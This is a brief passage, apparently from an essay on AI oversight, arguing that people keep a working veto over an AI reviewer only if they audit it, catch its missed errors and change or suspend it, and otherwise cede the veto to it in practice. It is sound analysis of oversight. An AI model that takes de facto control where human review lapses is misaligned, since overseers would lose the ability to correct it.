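Whether people keep control therefore depends on how they use their power over the AI reviewer. If they regularly find errors it missed and change or suspend it as a result, they have a working veto over the system, though not over most individual decisions. If they only read its reports, the AI reviewer holds the veto in practice.
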